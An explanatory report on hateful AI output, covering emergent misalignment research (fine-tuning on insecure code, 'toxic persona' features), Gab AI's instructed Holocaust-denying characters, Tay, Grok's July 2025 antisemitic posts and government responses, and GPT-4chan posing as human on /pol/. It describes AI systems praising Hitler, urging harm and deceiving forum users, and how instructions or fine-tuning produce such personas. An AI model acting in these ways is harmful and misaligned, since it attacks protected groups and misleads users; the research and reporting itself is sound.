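Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 requests for simple code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the models neutral questions, such as what they wished for or what to do when bored. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

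In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code and gave a harmless reason, such as a course on computer security. Training on this version produced almost no misaligned answers, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. An assistant that gives a teacher the flawed example they asked for is being helpful, unlike one that maliciously slips a flaw into a beginner's program.

This contrast may not hold for every model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. The versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. Such low rates are hard to measure, but a more sensitive test of the first training step found a small difference in the expected direction.

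Lost inhibitions may contribute to emergent misalignment, but they don't explain all the results. A sceptical forum post, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, argues that fine-tuning undoes OpenAI's controls and returns the model to something like its original, pretrained state. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also describes the effect as an erosion of safety training. However, in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the original study, Evans, one of its researchers, reports that the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model fine-tuned to accept them. Base models, which have no safety training to lose, also became misaligned.

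### Which of the results were hateful

Many of the best-known answers were harmful but were not hate speech, because they did not attack anyone for a protected characteristic. They included suggestions that AI should enslave humans, that a bored user should take a large dose of sleeping pills, and that a user tired of her husband should bake him muffins with antifreeze.

The clearest hateful answers concerned Nazism. One model called Hitler a "misunderstood genius", according to Fortune (2025), and Evans describes sympathy or admiration for the Nazis as "pretty common" in the answers. Praise for Hitler can convey contempt for Jews without mentioning them, so it fits the definition of implicit hate speech. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about follow-up work, also lists "rampant sexism" among the behaviours. These descriptions don't give a rate for hateful answers, and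 the 20% figure counts them together with all the others.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including discrimination and abusive content. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured how much of the possible increase in each behaviour occurred. If $r$ is the rate before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the score is

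$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer the judges counted was bad. For example, if a model gave discriminatory answers 10% of the time, a score of 0.18 would mean a rise to about 26%.

Models trained on insecure code had an average discrimination score of 0.18, but a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions. The usual test can therefore miss discrimination completely. The table shows five of the models, with scores averaged over the datasets.

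| Model | Abusive content | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.644 | 0.698 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.311 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.191 | 0.170 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.046 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.000 | −0.001 |

The two newest models, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.8, changed least, but that doesn't prove newer models are safer. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method didn't change part of the model. Ministral also scored nearly seven percentage points lower on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may come from reduced ability. The discrimination score compares answers with a reference answer, so it probably covers biased answers that aren't hate speech.

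### OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations down into many simpler components called features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and only a few are active at any time. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features.

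Researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 44 prompts and ranked the models' internal features by how much their activity had risen after fine-tuning. From the top 1,000, they selected the ten that best controlled misalignment when strengthened or weakened by activation steering. They named the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona".

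Wang and colleagues interpreted this feature by searching public web text and chat logs for the passages that activated it most. The web passages were mostly quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen joking about their attacks. One came from a news report on an award that mocks sexist remarks, so the feature can respond to text that reports sexism as well as text that endorses it. In the chat logs, it responded to racist jokes, requests to make a text more offensive, and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. It responded most to jailbreaks that told the model to play an amoral character.

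Strengthening the feature in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. This is evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour. But the main test counted malicious intent and illegal or unethical advice, and didn't score hate speech separately. The feature's name describes the text that activates it, and its measured effects included more recommendations to break the law, so these results don't show that it specifically controls hateful output.

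Wang and colleagues attribute this spread to the many characters, some of them malicious, that a model learns to imitate during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters that would give such advice, because this makes the training examples more probable. Those characters also behave badly on other subjects.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model's answers are a mixture of a malicious character, with weight $w$, and a helpful one. If the malicious character would write a given training answer with probability $p_m$ and the helpful one with probability $p_h$, Bayes' rule gives the malicious character a new weight of

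$$w'=\frac{w\,p_m}{w\,p_m+(1-w)\,p_h}.$$

Suppose $w$ is 1%, and the malicious character would hide a flaw in a beginner's code half the time and the helpful one 1% of the time. One example of a hidden flaw then raises the malicious character's weight to about 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If a teacher has asked for flawed code, both characters would supply it equally often, so the weight stays at 1%. Real training changes a model far more gradually, and nobody has shown that it follows this rule, but the calculation matches the results of the original control experiment.

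The feature may also be useful as an early warning sign, because its activity had already risen when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model still scored zero for misalignment. In this experiment, 35 training steps on secure code were enough to reduce the model's misalignment score to 0.1%.

### Does hateful human writing have this effect?

Even if the malicious characters come from human writing, the human-written text that Wang and colleagues tested did little to bring them out. The several sets of text, which included real insecure code and wrong answers to mathematics problems, barely activated the toxic persona feature, and models that stayed coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. None of the sets consisted of hate speech, however, and the researchers did not rule out an effect from more clearly malicious writing.

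Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested writing closer to the features and found similar features in four open-weight models. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. They labelled the most powerful feature in Gemma 2 9B "Prescriptive Gender Morality", which suggests that some of these features are tied to sexism.

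They then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. Many described villains, domination and manipulation, and often came from fan sites about fictional characters. Others were blogs and opinion pieces on political or moral subjects, and some shared only a mocking or cynical tone. The models' training data is secret, so these documents show what kind of text activates the features, but they don't prove where the features came from.

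Vetter and colleagues next fine-tuned models on 1,000 of these documents. One language model had written a prompt for each document, and another had removed web clutter. For comparison, they had a language model write new questions and answers from the same documents. The table shows results with the same number of examples and the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

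| Training text | Model | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written documents | Gemma 2 9B | 2.29% | 73.33% |
| Human-written documents | Gemma 3 27B | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | Gemma 2 9B | 6.25% | 16.25% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | Gemma 3 27B | 10.42% | 9.58% |

The subject of the documents mattered too. After training on synthetic pairs based on random web pages, Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers only 3.75% of the time and Gemma 3 only 3.96%.

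The results for human writing are hard to interpret, because a model that produces nonsense can't show a coherent bad character. When trained on half as many human-written documents at one-tenth the learning rate, Gemma 3 stayed coherent and gave misaligned answers only 0.83% of the time. But at that lower learning rate, even the full synthetic set produced a rate of just 2.08%. The experiment shows that synthetic pairs work better at causing misalignment, but not whether human writing could work under other conditions.

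Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character the model already knows to its role as an assistant. A malicious answer to a question shows the assistant itself behaving badly, while a fan page about a villain describes someone else, even when it follows a prompt. They could not tell whether the format or the machine-written phrasing made the difference.

This suggests that the hateful content of forum posts may not be enough on its own to cause emergent misalignment. But forum posts could be more likely to cause it than fan pages, because their writers express hatred in their own voices and many posts are replies, which makes them more like conversation. A model trained on them would still learn to write hateful text, but Domingues and colleagues would not count that as emergent, since it is what the training taught. It is not known whether such a model would also give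 poisonous recipes or dangerous medical advice.

There appears to be no published test of whether training on 4chan posts makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Vetter and colleagues knew of no case in which fine-tuning on human-written data had caused emergent misalignment. The earlier experiment that mixed 4chan posts into Olmo-1B's pretraining data measured toxicity and resistance to attack, but not harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. GPT-4chan's rant in reply to "hi" is not evidence either way, because the rant resembled the model's training data.

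The nearest evidence concerns swearing and hate symbols. The forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports that training on profanity and training on insecure code produced different misaligned personas. Betley's team also got misaligned answers from a model trained on lists of numbers that included 666 and the neo-Nazi code 1488. A model instructed to be evil had generated the lists.

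Cleaning up the pretraining data may not prevent harmful training from spreading beyond its subject. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that all four of its models became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful advice, even the one whose pretraining data had extra examples of well-behaved AI. The filtering targeted discussion of AI, not villains or hateful posts, so filtering those might still help.

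### Persona or similarity to the training data

Nadaf's experiment provides some of the most direct support for the persona account. Qwen2.5-14B processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, differences in the activations reflected the speaker's character. Across four subjects, these differences lay largely in the same small set of directions, or subspace.

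Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from its activations $h$:

$$h'=h-VV^{\top}h,$$

where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

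The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, which makes the 0.0% less impressive. The intervention may have kept it from learning anything harmful that could spread. When Nadaf instead removed the subspace after fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell by only 36%. All these results come from one model of moderate size.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil persona. They argue that bad behaviour spreads to prompts that the original model represents in much the same way as the training data. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured the distance

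$$d=1-\cos(h,\mu),$$

where $h$ is the original model's activations for the prompt and $\mu$ is the average for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models and scored how evil the answers were. The greater the distance, the less evil the answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A perfect inverse ranking would give −1. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

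The −0.73 somewhat overstates how well distance predicts any one answer, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result from each model's best layer. But the pattern appeared across many layers, and misalignment also fell by 52.5% on average when Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content.

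They also challenge the claim that misaligned models share one internal direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions produced by bad medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. Nadaf found that three fine-tuned models had changed in nearly the same direction, but all three had trained on bad advice, so the finding may not apply to models trained on other kinds of harmful data.

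The researchers' argument against personas is weaker. They conclude that fine-tuning does something different from adopting a persona because the average correlation with distance was −0.08 when they merely instructed models to be evil. But the correlation varied widely between models, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma 3. In Olmo, an evil prompt and harmful fine-tuning gave almost the same correlation.

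Other evidence suggests that the persona, if there is one, is inconsistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model on six harmful datasets and asked it whether a description of a well-behaved AI or one of a misaligned AI fitted it better. After training on bad legal advice, the model always chose the well-behaved AI. Yet it gave at least one harmful answer to 92% of the test questions when it answered each one ten times.

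In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had GPT-4o answer a questionnaire about morality as 100 different people. The share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, but it also rose to 48% after training on secure code, so some of the damage comes from fine-tuning in general.

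The persona and similarity accounts are partly compatible. Evans had already reported that questions laid out like the coding exercises produced more misaligned answers, as the similarity account predicts. But similarity mainly explains where bad behaviour appears, not why a model trained on insecure code would praise Hitler instead of just giving careless answers. The model would do that only if it already associated hidden security flaws with other kinds of wrongdoing, and a malicious character is one plausible link. The evidence against a single evil persona is good, but it doesn't rule out several characters, each tied to different training data.

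The two accounts imply different behavior in a chatbot trained on /pol/ posts. If the spread depends on similarity, the chatbot's hostility should extend mainly to subjects and formats close to the board's, such as arguments about immigration. If the posts bring out a generally malicious character, the chatbot should also give more harmful answers to questions about medicine or money.

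## Hateful chatbots made by instruction and context

A model can write like a Holocaust denier without fine-tuning on hateful posts, because it learned how during pretraining. The right context can be enough to make it do so.

### What goes into the context

When someone tags a chatbot in a thread on a social network, the chatbot's context consists of the operator's system prompt, the earlier posts in the thread, which anyone may have written, and the user's request.

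The system prompt can simply list opinions. A model assigned a belief this way will usually write like someone who holds it. If the belief is hateful, the model may refuse instead, depending on its post-training and the prompt's wording.

An operator can make a chatbot hateful with fewer words by assigning it a character. An operator who names Hitler doesn't need to list his opinions, because the pretraining data already contain them. A character can also be hateful without stating any hateful opinion. In 2023, 4chan users adapted existing chatbots to play a Black woman and a young LGBTQ+ leftist, according to GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology. They built both characters out of stereotypes, a form of implicit hate that expresses contempt through caricature.

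An instruction to match the tone of a thread gives the earlier posts more influence. In a thread about gardening, that instruction produces a friendly reply. Among neo-Nazis it can produce a hateful one, so an operator who tests it only on ordinary conversations will see nothing wrong. Each reply $y$ then joins the thread, and the next request arrives with the earlier posts

$$h'=(h,u,y).$$

A single hateful reply therefore makes another more likely, even if the next user only asks what the first one meant.

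### Gab AI

Gab's chatbots are the clearest case of hateful output by design. Gab launched Gab AI in January 2024. A month later, in the WIRED article *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*, Gilbert counted 91 characters, including Hitler, Donald Trump and the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski. Gilbert reported that some characters were labeled as parodies, but Hitler and Trump were not.

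Gab's default assistant, Arya, listed its instructions in response to prompts designed to reveal them. According to the list, Arya was to believe that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated, that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 US election was rigged. It was also to treat the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory about the deliberate displacement of white people, as a valid phenomenon. Chatbots can invent instructions when asked for them, so the list isn't proof on its own. But Gab's founder and chief executive, Andrew Torba, didn't deny it when WIRED asked, and replied that "we have built something people want".

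Gab's Hitler character denied the Holocaust. So did a character called Tay, which was probably named after Microsoft's chatbot. Gab's description of Tay said only that it was "sassy and offensive". Gab also made left-leaning characters, which attacked Gab itself. One, a trans rights activist, called it a platform with a history of harbouring hate speech. The characters probably all ran on the same model, in which case their instructions account for most of the difference between them.

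It is less clear whether Gab also trained the underlying model on hateful text. WIRED could not establish which model Gab was using. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI* (2025) describes the model as trained on posts from Gab, but also says that no public information exists about its training. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *MechaHitler and the New Age of Digital Antisemitism* also describes Gab AI as "trained" to deny the Holocaust. Only the instructions are documented, and they would be enough to explain Arya's answers.

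In early 2024 Torba told WIRED that the platform was "unbiased and uncensored" because it allowed a variety of views. That description fits the range of characters but not Arya's instructions. By July 2025 he was advertising Arya's bias. In an email to Gab users, quoted by Blue Square, he boasted that Arya was the only model to test consistently on the right of the political spectrum. Grok had just produced its antisemitic posts, and Torba wrote that Arya worked on the same principle, "not as a temporary bug, but as a foundational feature".

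From 12 July 2025, four days after Grok's worst posts, people outside Gab could get replies from Arya by tagging the Gab AI account on X. Over the next few weeks, Blue Square counted more than 92,000 posts tagging the account, more than 56,000 replies and over 9 million impressions (displays of a post on a screen). That is about 160 impressions per reply if the total covers only the replies. About a quarter of the account's posts fell under Blue Square's tracking of antisemitism, Jewish culture and Israel. This figure counts posts by topic and doesn't show how many were antisemitic, although Blue Square gives examples that plainly were.

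Torba claimed that the chatbots on Gab itself were gaining 100,000 users a week. When WIRED asked for evidence, he answered that he was the CEO and had given WIRED the number.

### Tay and the far right's interest in chatbots

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, learned from its conversations on Twitter, and its first exchanges were harmless. According to *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Koblentz-Stenzler, 2024), users of /pol/ then organised to feed it offensive material, and within hours Tay was posting slurs and Holocaust denial. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours of its release. Microsoft's mistake was to let strangers shape a public chatbot without anticipating that some of them would be malicious.

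Some on the far right believe in "Tay's Law", their name for the claim that any sufficiently advanced AI will become a white supremacist unless its makers prevent it. Tay is poor evidence for this, since it took a coordinated campaign to make it produce hateful text. Gab AI is evidence against it, because if models drifted towards Holocaust denial on their own, Gab would not have needed to write that position into Arya's instructions, and Gab AI's left-leaning characters would not have denounced Gab.

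The belief that mainstream chatbots are biased helps to explain the demand for less restricted models. Koblentz-Stenzler monitored far-right forums and publications between April and July 2023 and found users complaining that these chatbots were biased against them. Many blamed Jews for the restrictions. Some discussed ways around safeguards or removed them from openly available models.

There is less evidence of what extremists have done with such models. Koblentz-Stenzler points to networks of automated accounts that posted hateful and nationalist content alongside stray chatbot refusals, which their operators had evidently failed to remove. The refusals show that some of the operators were using a commercial chatbot and that its safeguards sometimes worked. 404 Media's *Founder of Neo-Nazi Group the Base Instructs Followers to Use 'Uncensored' AI* reports that the leader had a small following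 and that his posts got little engagement. 404 Media found no evidence of what, if anything, his followers had generated.

Training a hateful model also takes more skill than instructing an existing one to be hateful. The forum 8kun, formerly 8chan, was training a chatbot on its own content in early 2024, and WIRED found the published responses practically incoherent. Gab, which used written instructions, had 91 working characters within about a month.

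Several experts told WIRED that such chatbots could radicalise people. As support, the article cites a man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow after a chatbot encouraged him to kill the Queen. That chatbot was playing his girlfriend, so the case concerns encouragement to violence and is not evidence about the effects of hateful text.

### Grok's first episodes in 2025

Grok is harder to classify than Gab AI or Tay because its owner, instructions, users and training may all have contributed to its hateful output. Musk launched it in November 2023 as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. X users can tag it in a post and get a short public reply.

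Grok's instructions had caused trouble twice before July 2025. In February, users found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that an xAI engineer blamed an employee for making the change without approval. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. The term refers to an unfounded claim that white farmers there are victims of an organised killing campaign. xAI attributed the replies to an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

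The reply about baseball called the claim "highly debated" and mentioned that South African courts had described it as imagined, so it did not simply endorse the claim. The instruction's main effect in that reply was to force the subject into an unrelated conversation, which shows how far a system prompt can steer a reply away from the user's question.

Also in May, Grok wrote that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust and suggested that politics might have influenced the numbers. xAI blamed this on the same kind of modification. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

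### The posts of July 2025

In June, Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training Grok. Many of the replies were false, including a claim that second-hand smoke doesn't exist. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved "significantly". That weekend xAI added two instructions to the published system prompt: to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

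At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a separate update to the software around Grok brought back a set of old instructions, according to an xAI statement reproduced by Engadget. The instructions stayed in force for 16 hours, until xAI disabled Grok's replies on the afternoon of 8 July.

During those hours a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok matched her to an X account that had a Jewish surname and had mocked children killed in floods in Texas, and it added a stock antisemitic phrase about such surnames. The identification was probably wrong. NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, and the account seemed to have no connection with the woman. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok answered with stereotypes about Jews. Under a post by Torba, who was enjoying this, a commenter asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem.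 Grok named Hitler, and in a later reply it wrote approvingly of his methods, including camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", a name from a video game.

NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. Engadget notes that Grok also made some Nazi references without any such prompting.

On 21 July, fourteen US senators and two representatives, from both parties, wrote to Musk about the posts. They said Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope over 100 times in an hour, but didn't identify the trope or give a source for the count (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). If the count is right, Grok wrote many more antisemitic posts than the handful of screenshots that most news reports relied on, though the count doesn't show how many people saw them.

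### The instructions or the model

Musk and xAI offered three explanations within four days. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate, which would make Grok a case like Tay. On 12 July, xAI blamed the restored instructions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the company also ruled out the underlying language model as the cause. The same day, in a post that Maginative (2025) reprints, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

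The two statements of 12 July conflict less than they seem to, because xAI was explaining one night's posts, while Musk was complaining that it was hard to keep Grok from being either "woke" or a Nazi. A day later he described the internet as mostly left-wing text with a smaller amount of right-wing text, so by "garbage" he may have meant the material that made Grok too liberal for his taste as much as the material that made it antisemitic. But his claim that a better prompt could not fix the problem still contradicts xAI's claim that it had.

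xAI did have evidence for its account. Its engineers ran ablations, which means that they removed parts of the instructions and checked whether the behaviour changed. They traced it to three lines. The first told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending the politically correct, the second to reflect the tone and context of a post, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to set aside its "core values" for the sake of engagement, and to reinforce whatever leanings were already in the thread.

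The three lines don't include the instruction about politically incorrect claims, which many news reports blamed. xAI removed that instruction on 8 July, but The Decoder found a slightly longer version in the revised prompts, which now required empirical evidence instead of anecdotes. xAI evidently didn't think the instruction was the cause. Outsiders can't check, because xAI published the prompts without its test results.

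An ablation can show that Grok wrote hateful text with a line and stopped without it, but not whether another model would have done the same. None of the three lines mentions Jews or surnames, so Grok's association between the two came from either the thread or the model's parameters. Nearly every large model was probably exposed to that association in pretraining, but most don't bring it up when told to be engaging.

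Someone with access to the July 2025 version of Grok could test this by running the same threads through it and through other companies' models, with and without the three lines. The figures below are invented, and show how many hateful replies per 10,000 to expect under each explanation.

| Explanation | Grok without the lines | Grok with the lines | Other models with the lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
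| The instructions were at fault | 2 | 300 | 300 |
| The model was at fault | 250 | 300 | 5 |
| The instructions set off a weakness in the model | 2 | 300 | 5 |

In the last row, the problem would have begun in the model, as Musk said, and deleting the lines would have stopped the posts, as xAI said.

Someone could test the claim about echoing with X's own records, by checking whether a user had already written the trope in the same thread each of the hundred or so times Grok used it. If Grok often used it in threads where no user had, it wasn't just reflecting its users' tone. A record of the training data would help too. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts, but xAI has not disclosed how much of that text it used or how it filtered it.

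The end of the episode doesn't show what caused the posts, because xAI changed several things at once. It removed the lines, rewrote the surrounding software and announced that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. On 9 July it also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4. Any of these changes could have stopped the posts. The announcement about blocking also suggests that whatever filter Grok had before was inadequate, which neither xAI nor Musk addressed in their explanations. According to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

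Later events count somewhat against the view that the old instructions were the whole problem. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *France moves against Musk’s Grok chatbot after Holocaust denial claims* (2025), Grok wrote in French in November 2025 that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. xAI had removed the three lines four months earlier, but the thread again supplied some of the hate, because Grok was responding to claims by a French neo-Nazi convicted of Holocaust denial. In March 2026, users got abusive posts about Islam and Hinduism by asking Grok for "vulgar" comments, according to Harris's *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (2026). These were later versions of Grok, so they are weak evidence about the July 2025 model. The third row of the table still seems the most likely.

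### What governments did about Grok's text

Regulators have also investigated Grok for producing sexualised images of real people, including children. Those inquiries have moved faster and drawn more attention, and are easily mistaken for action against hate speech.

Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, was among the first to act on Grok's antisemitic posts. On 9 July 2025 he asked the European Commission to investigate under the Digital Services Act, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. That law obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, also called for a formal inquiry. The Commission summoned xAI to a meeting the following week, at about the time the US military signed a deal with the company, according to Swindle (2025),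 *Twitter AI’s Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting*. A Turkish court banned some of Grok's posts, though for insults to President Erdoğan and derogatory comments on Islam, according to The Times of Israel's *EU says taking Musk’s AI chatbot’s antisemitism extremely seriously*.

The American lawmakers asked Musk what xAI did to keep antisemitic material out of its training data, how it tested updates, and what had happened with the review it promised in May. They also asked whether it planned any version of Grok for which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug". They requested answers by 11 August 2025, but a company doesn't have to answer such a letter.

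On 19 September 2025 the Commission sent X a formal request for information, with questions about the antisemitic posts. Reuters' *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025) reports that, after the Auschwitz post, the Commission's spokesperson called Grok's output "appalling" and said X had an obligation to act on the risks. The Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok on 26 January 2026. Its announcement, which IT-Online reprints, covers the spread of illegal content in general, so it could include illegal hate speech. But its examples are sexualised images, and it mentions the antisemitic posts only as background.

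The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle, who studied X's compliance with the law, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok or mentioned it as a risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The article is mainly about images, but this argument applies equally to text. If the Commission accepts it, X would have to assess the risk of hateful replies before deploying a major change to Grok.

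The Commission has made two other decisions about X that do not concern Grok's text. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and withholding data from researchers. The Commission's list of breaches does not include failing to combat disinformation or hate speech, although *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) describes the fine as a penalty for that. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix its transparency and data access, according to *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026).

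France has gone furthest in taking legal action over Grok's text, because denying the Holocaust is a crime there. Grok's Auschwitz post stayed online for three days and had more than a million views, according to Scottish Legal News' *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot investigated for Holocaust denial*. Three government ministers reported it to prosecutors in Paris, who were already investigating X over its algorithm. heise online's *Next Holocaust denial by Grok* lists the possible offences as racist defamation and denial of crimes against humanity. The prosecutors added Grok's Holocaust denial to their case and later added the sexualised images.

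Police searched X's Paris office in February 2026, and in April Musk did not attend a voluntary interview. On 7 May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino, X and xAI under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). In French law, being under formal investigation makes someone an official suspect but doesn't mean there will be a trial. At the end of August, Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, and denial of crimes against humanity remained among the suspected offences. Musk has called the investigation politically motivated.

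To convict anyone over the Auschwitz post, the court would probably have to decide who is responsible for a sentence that no person wrote. Prosecutors have so far pursued the companies and the people who ran them.

In Britain, Grok's posts of March 2026 brought condemnation but no formal case about hate speech. *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (Carroll, 2026) reports that the government called them "sickening and irresponsible" and that MPs questioned X's head of global government affairs the next day. Much of the anger concerned posts that mocked the victims of football disasters. Those posts were cruel but not hate speech, since supporting a club is not a protected characteristic. LBC quotes a Grok reply to critics that contains the same point. The abuse about Islam and Hinduism is closer to the definition of hate speech, depending on whether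 a given post demeaned believers or only their religion.

The communications regulator, Ofcom, knew about the posts and can fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act. But its formal investigation of X, which began in January 2026, concerns images. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* (2026) explains that Ofcom concluded it could not investigate xAI's own Grok service because the service neither lets users interact with one another nor works as a search engine. The Act can cover a hateful reply that Grok posts on X, but not the same words in a private conversation on xAI's service.

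## GPT-4chan on a live forum, and the dispute over harm and release

In 2022, Yannic Kilcher let GPT-4chan, a model he had fine-tuned on posts from the /pol/ board, write there as if it were a person. Unlike readers of Grok's posts on X, the board's users had no notice that a machine was writing. Researchers then argued over whether Kilcher had harmed anyone and whether he should have released the model to the public.

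### The bots on /pol/

Kilcher ran one bot at first and then added nine more, according to Mellor's *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (2022). Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) reports that the nine made about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, which is more than one a minute each. Kilcher estimated that this was over 10% of the board's posts that day. The estimate is plausible, because the /pol/ dataset he used for training averages roughly 110,000 posts a day, and 15,000 is about 14% of that. He then upgraded the bots and ran them for another day. They had written more than 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads by the time he stopped, according to The Next Web.

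Kilcher had disguised the bots' location so that they seemed to post from the Seychelles, and users soon noticed and named the poster "seychelles anon", according to The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022). Some suspected a government agent or a team of people. Others ruled out a bot because the replies didn't read like one. The model had learned from people who posted pictures without any text, and since it couldn't post pictures, it sometimes made empty posts, which gave it away as a bot. Even then, nobody on the board brought up language models, as The Gradient points out. Users went on accusing one another of being bots after Kilcher had switched his off.

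### The public release

Kilcher revealed the project in a YouTube video on 3 June 2022 and released the trained model, code for running it on a server, and a website where anyone could try it. He did not release the code for the bots. He put the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and had told the company about it a few weeks earlier. At that time, Hugging Face had no way to restrict access to a single model.

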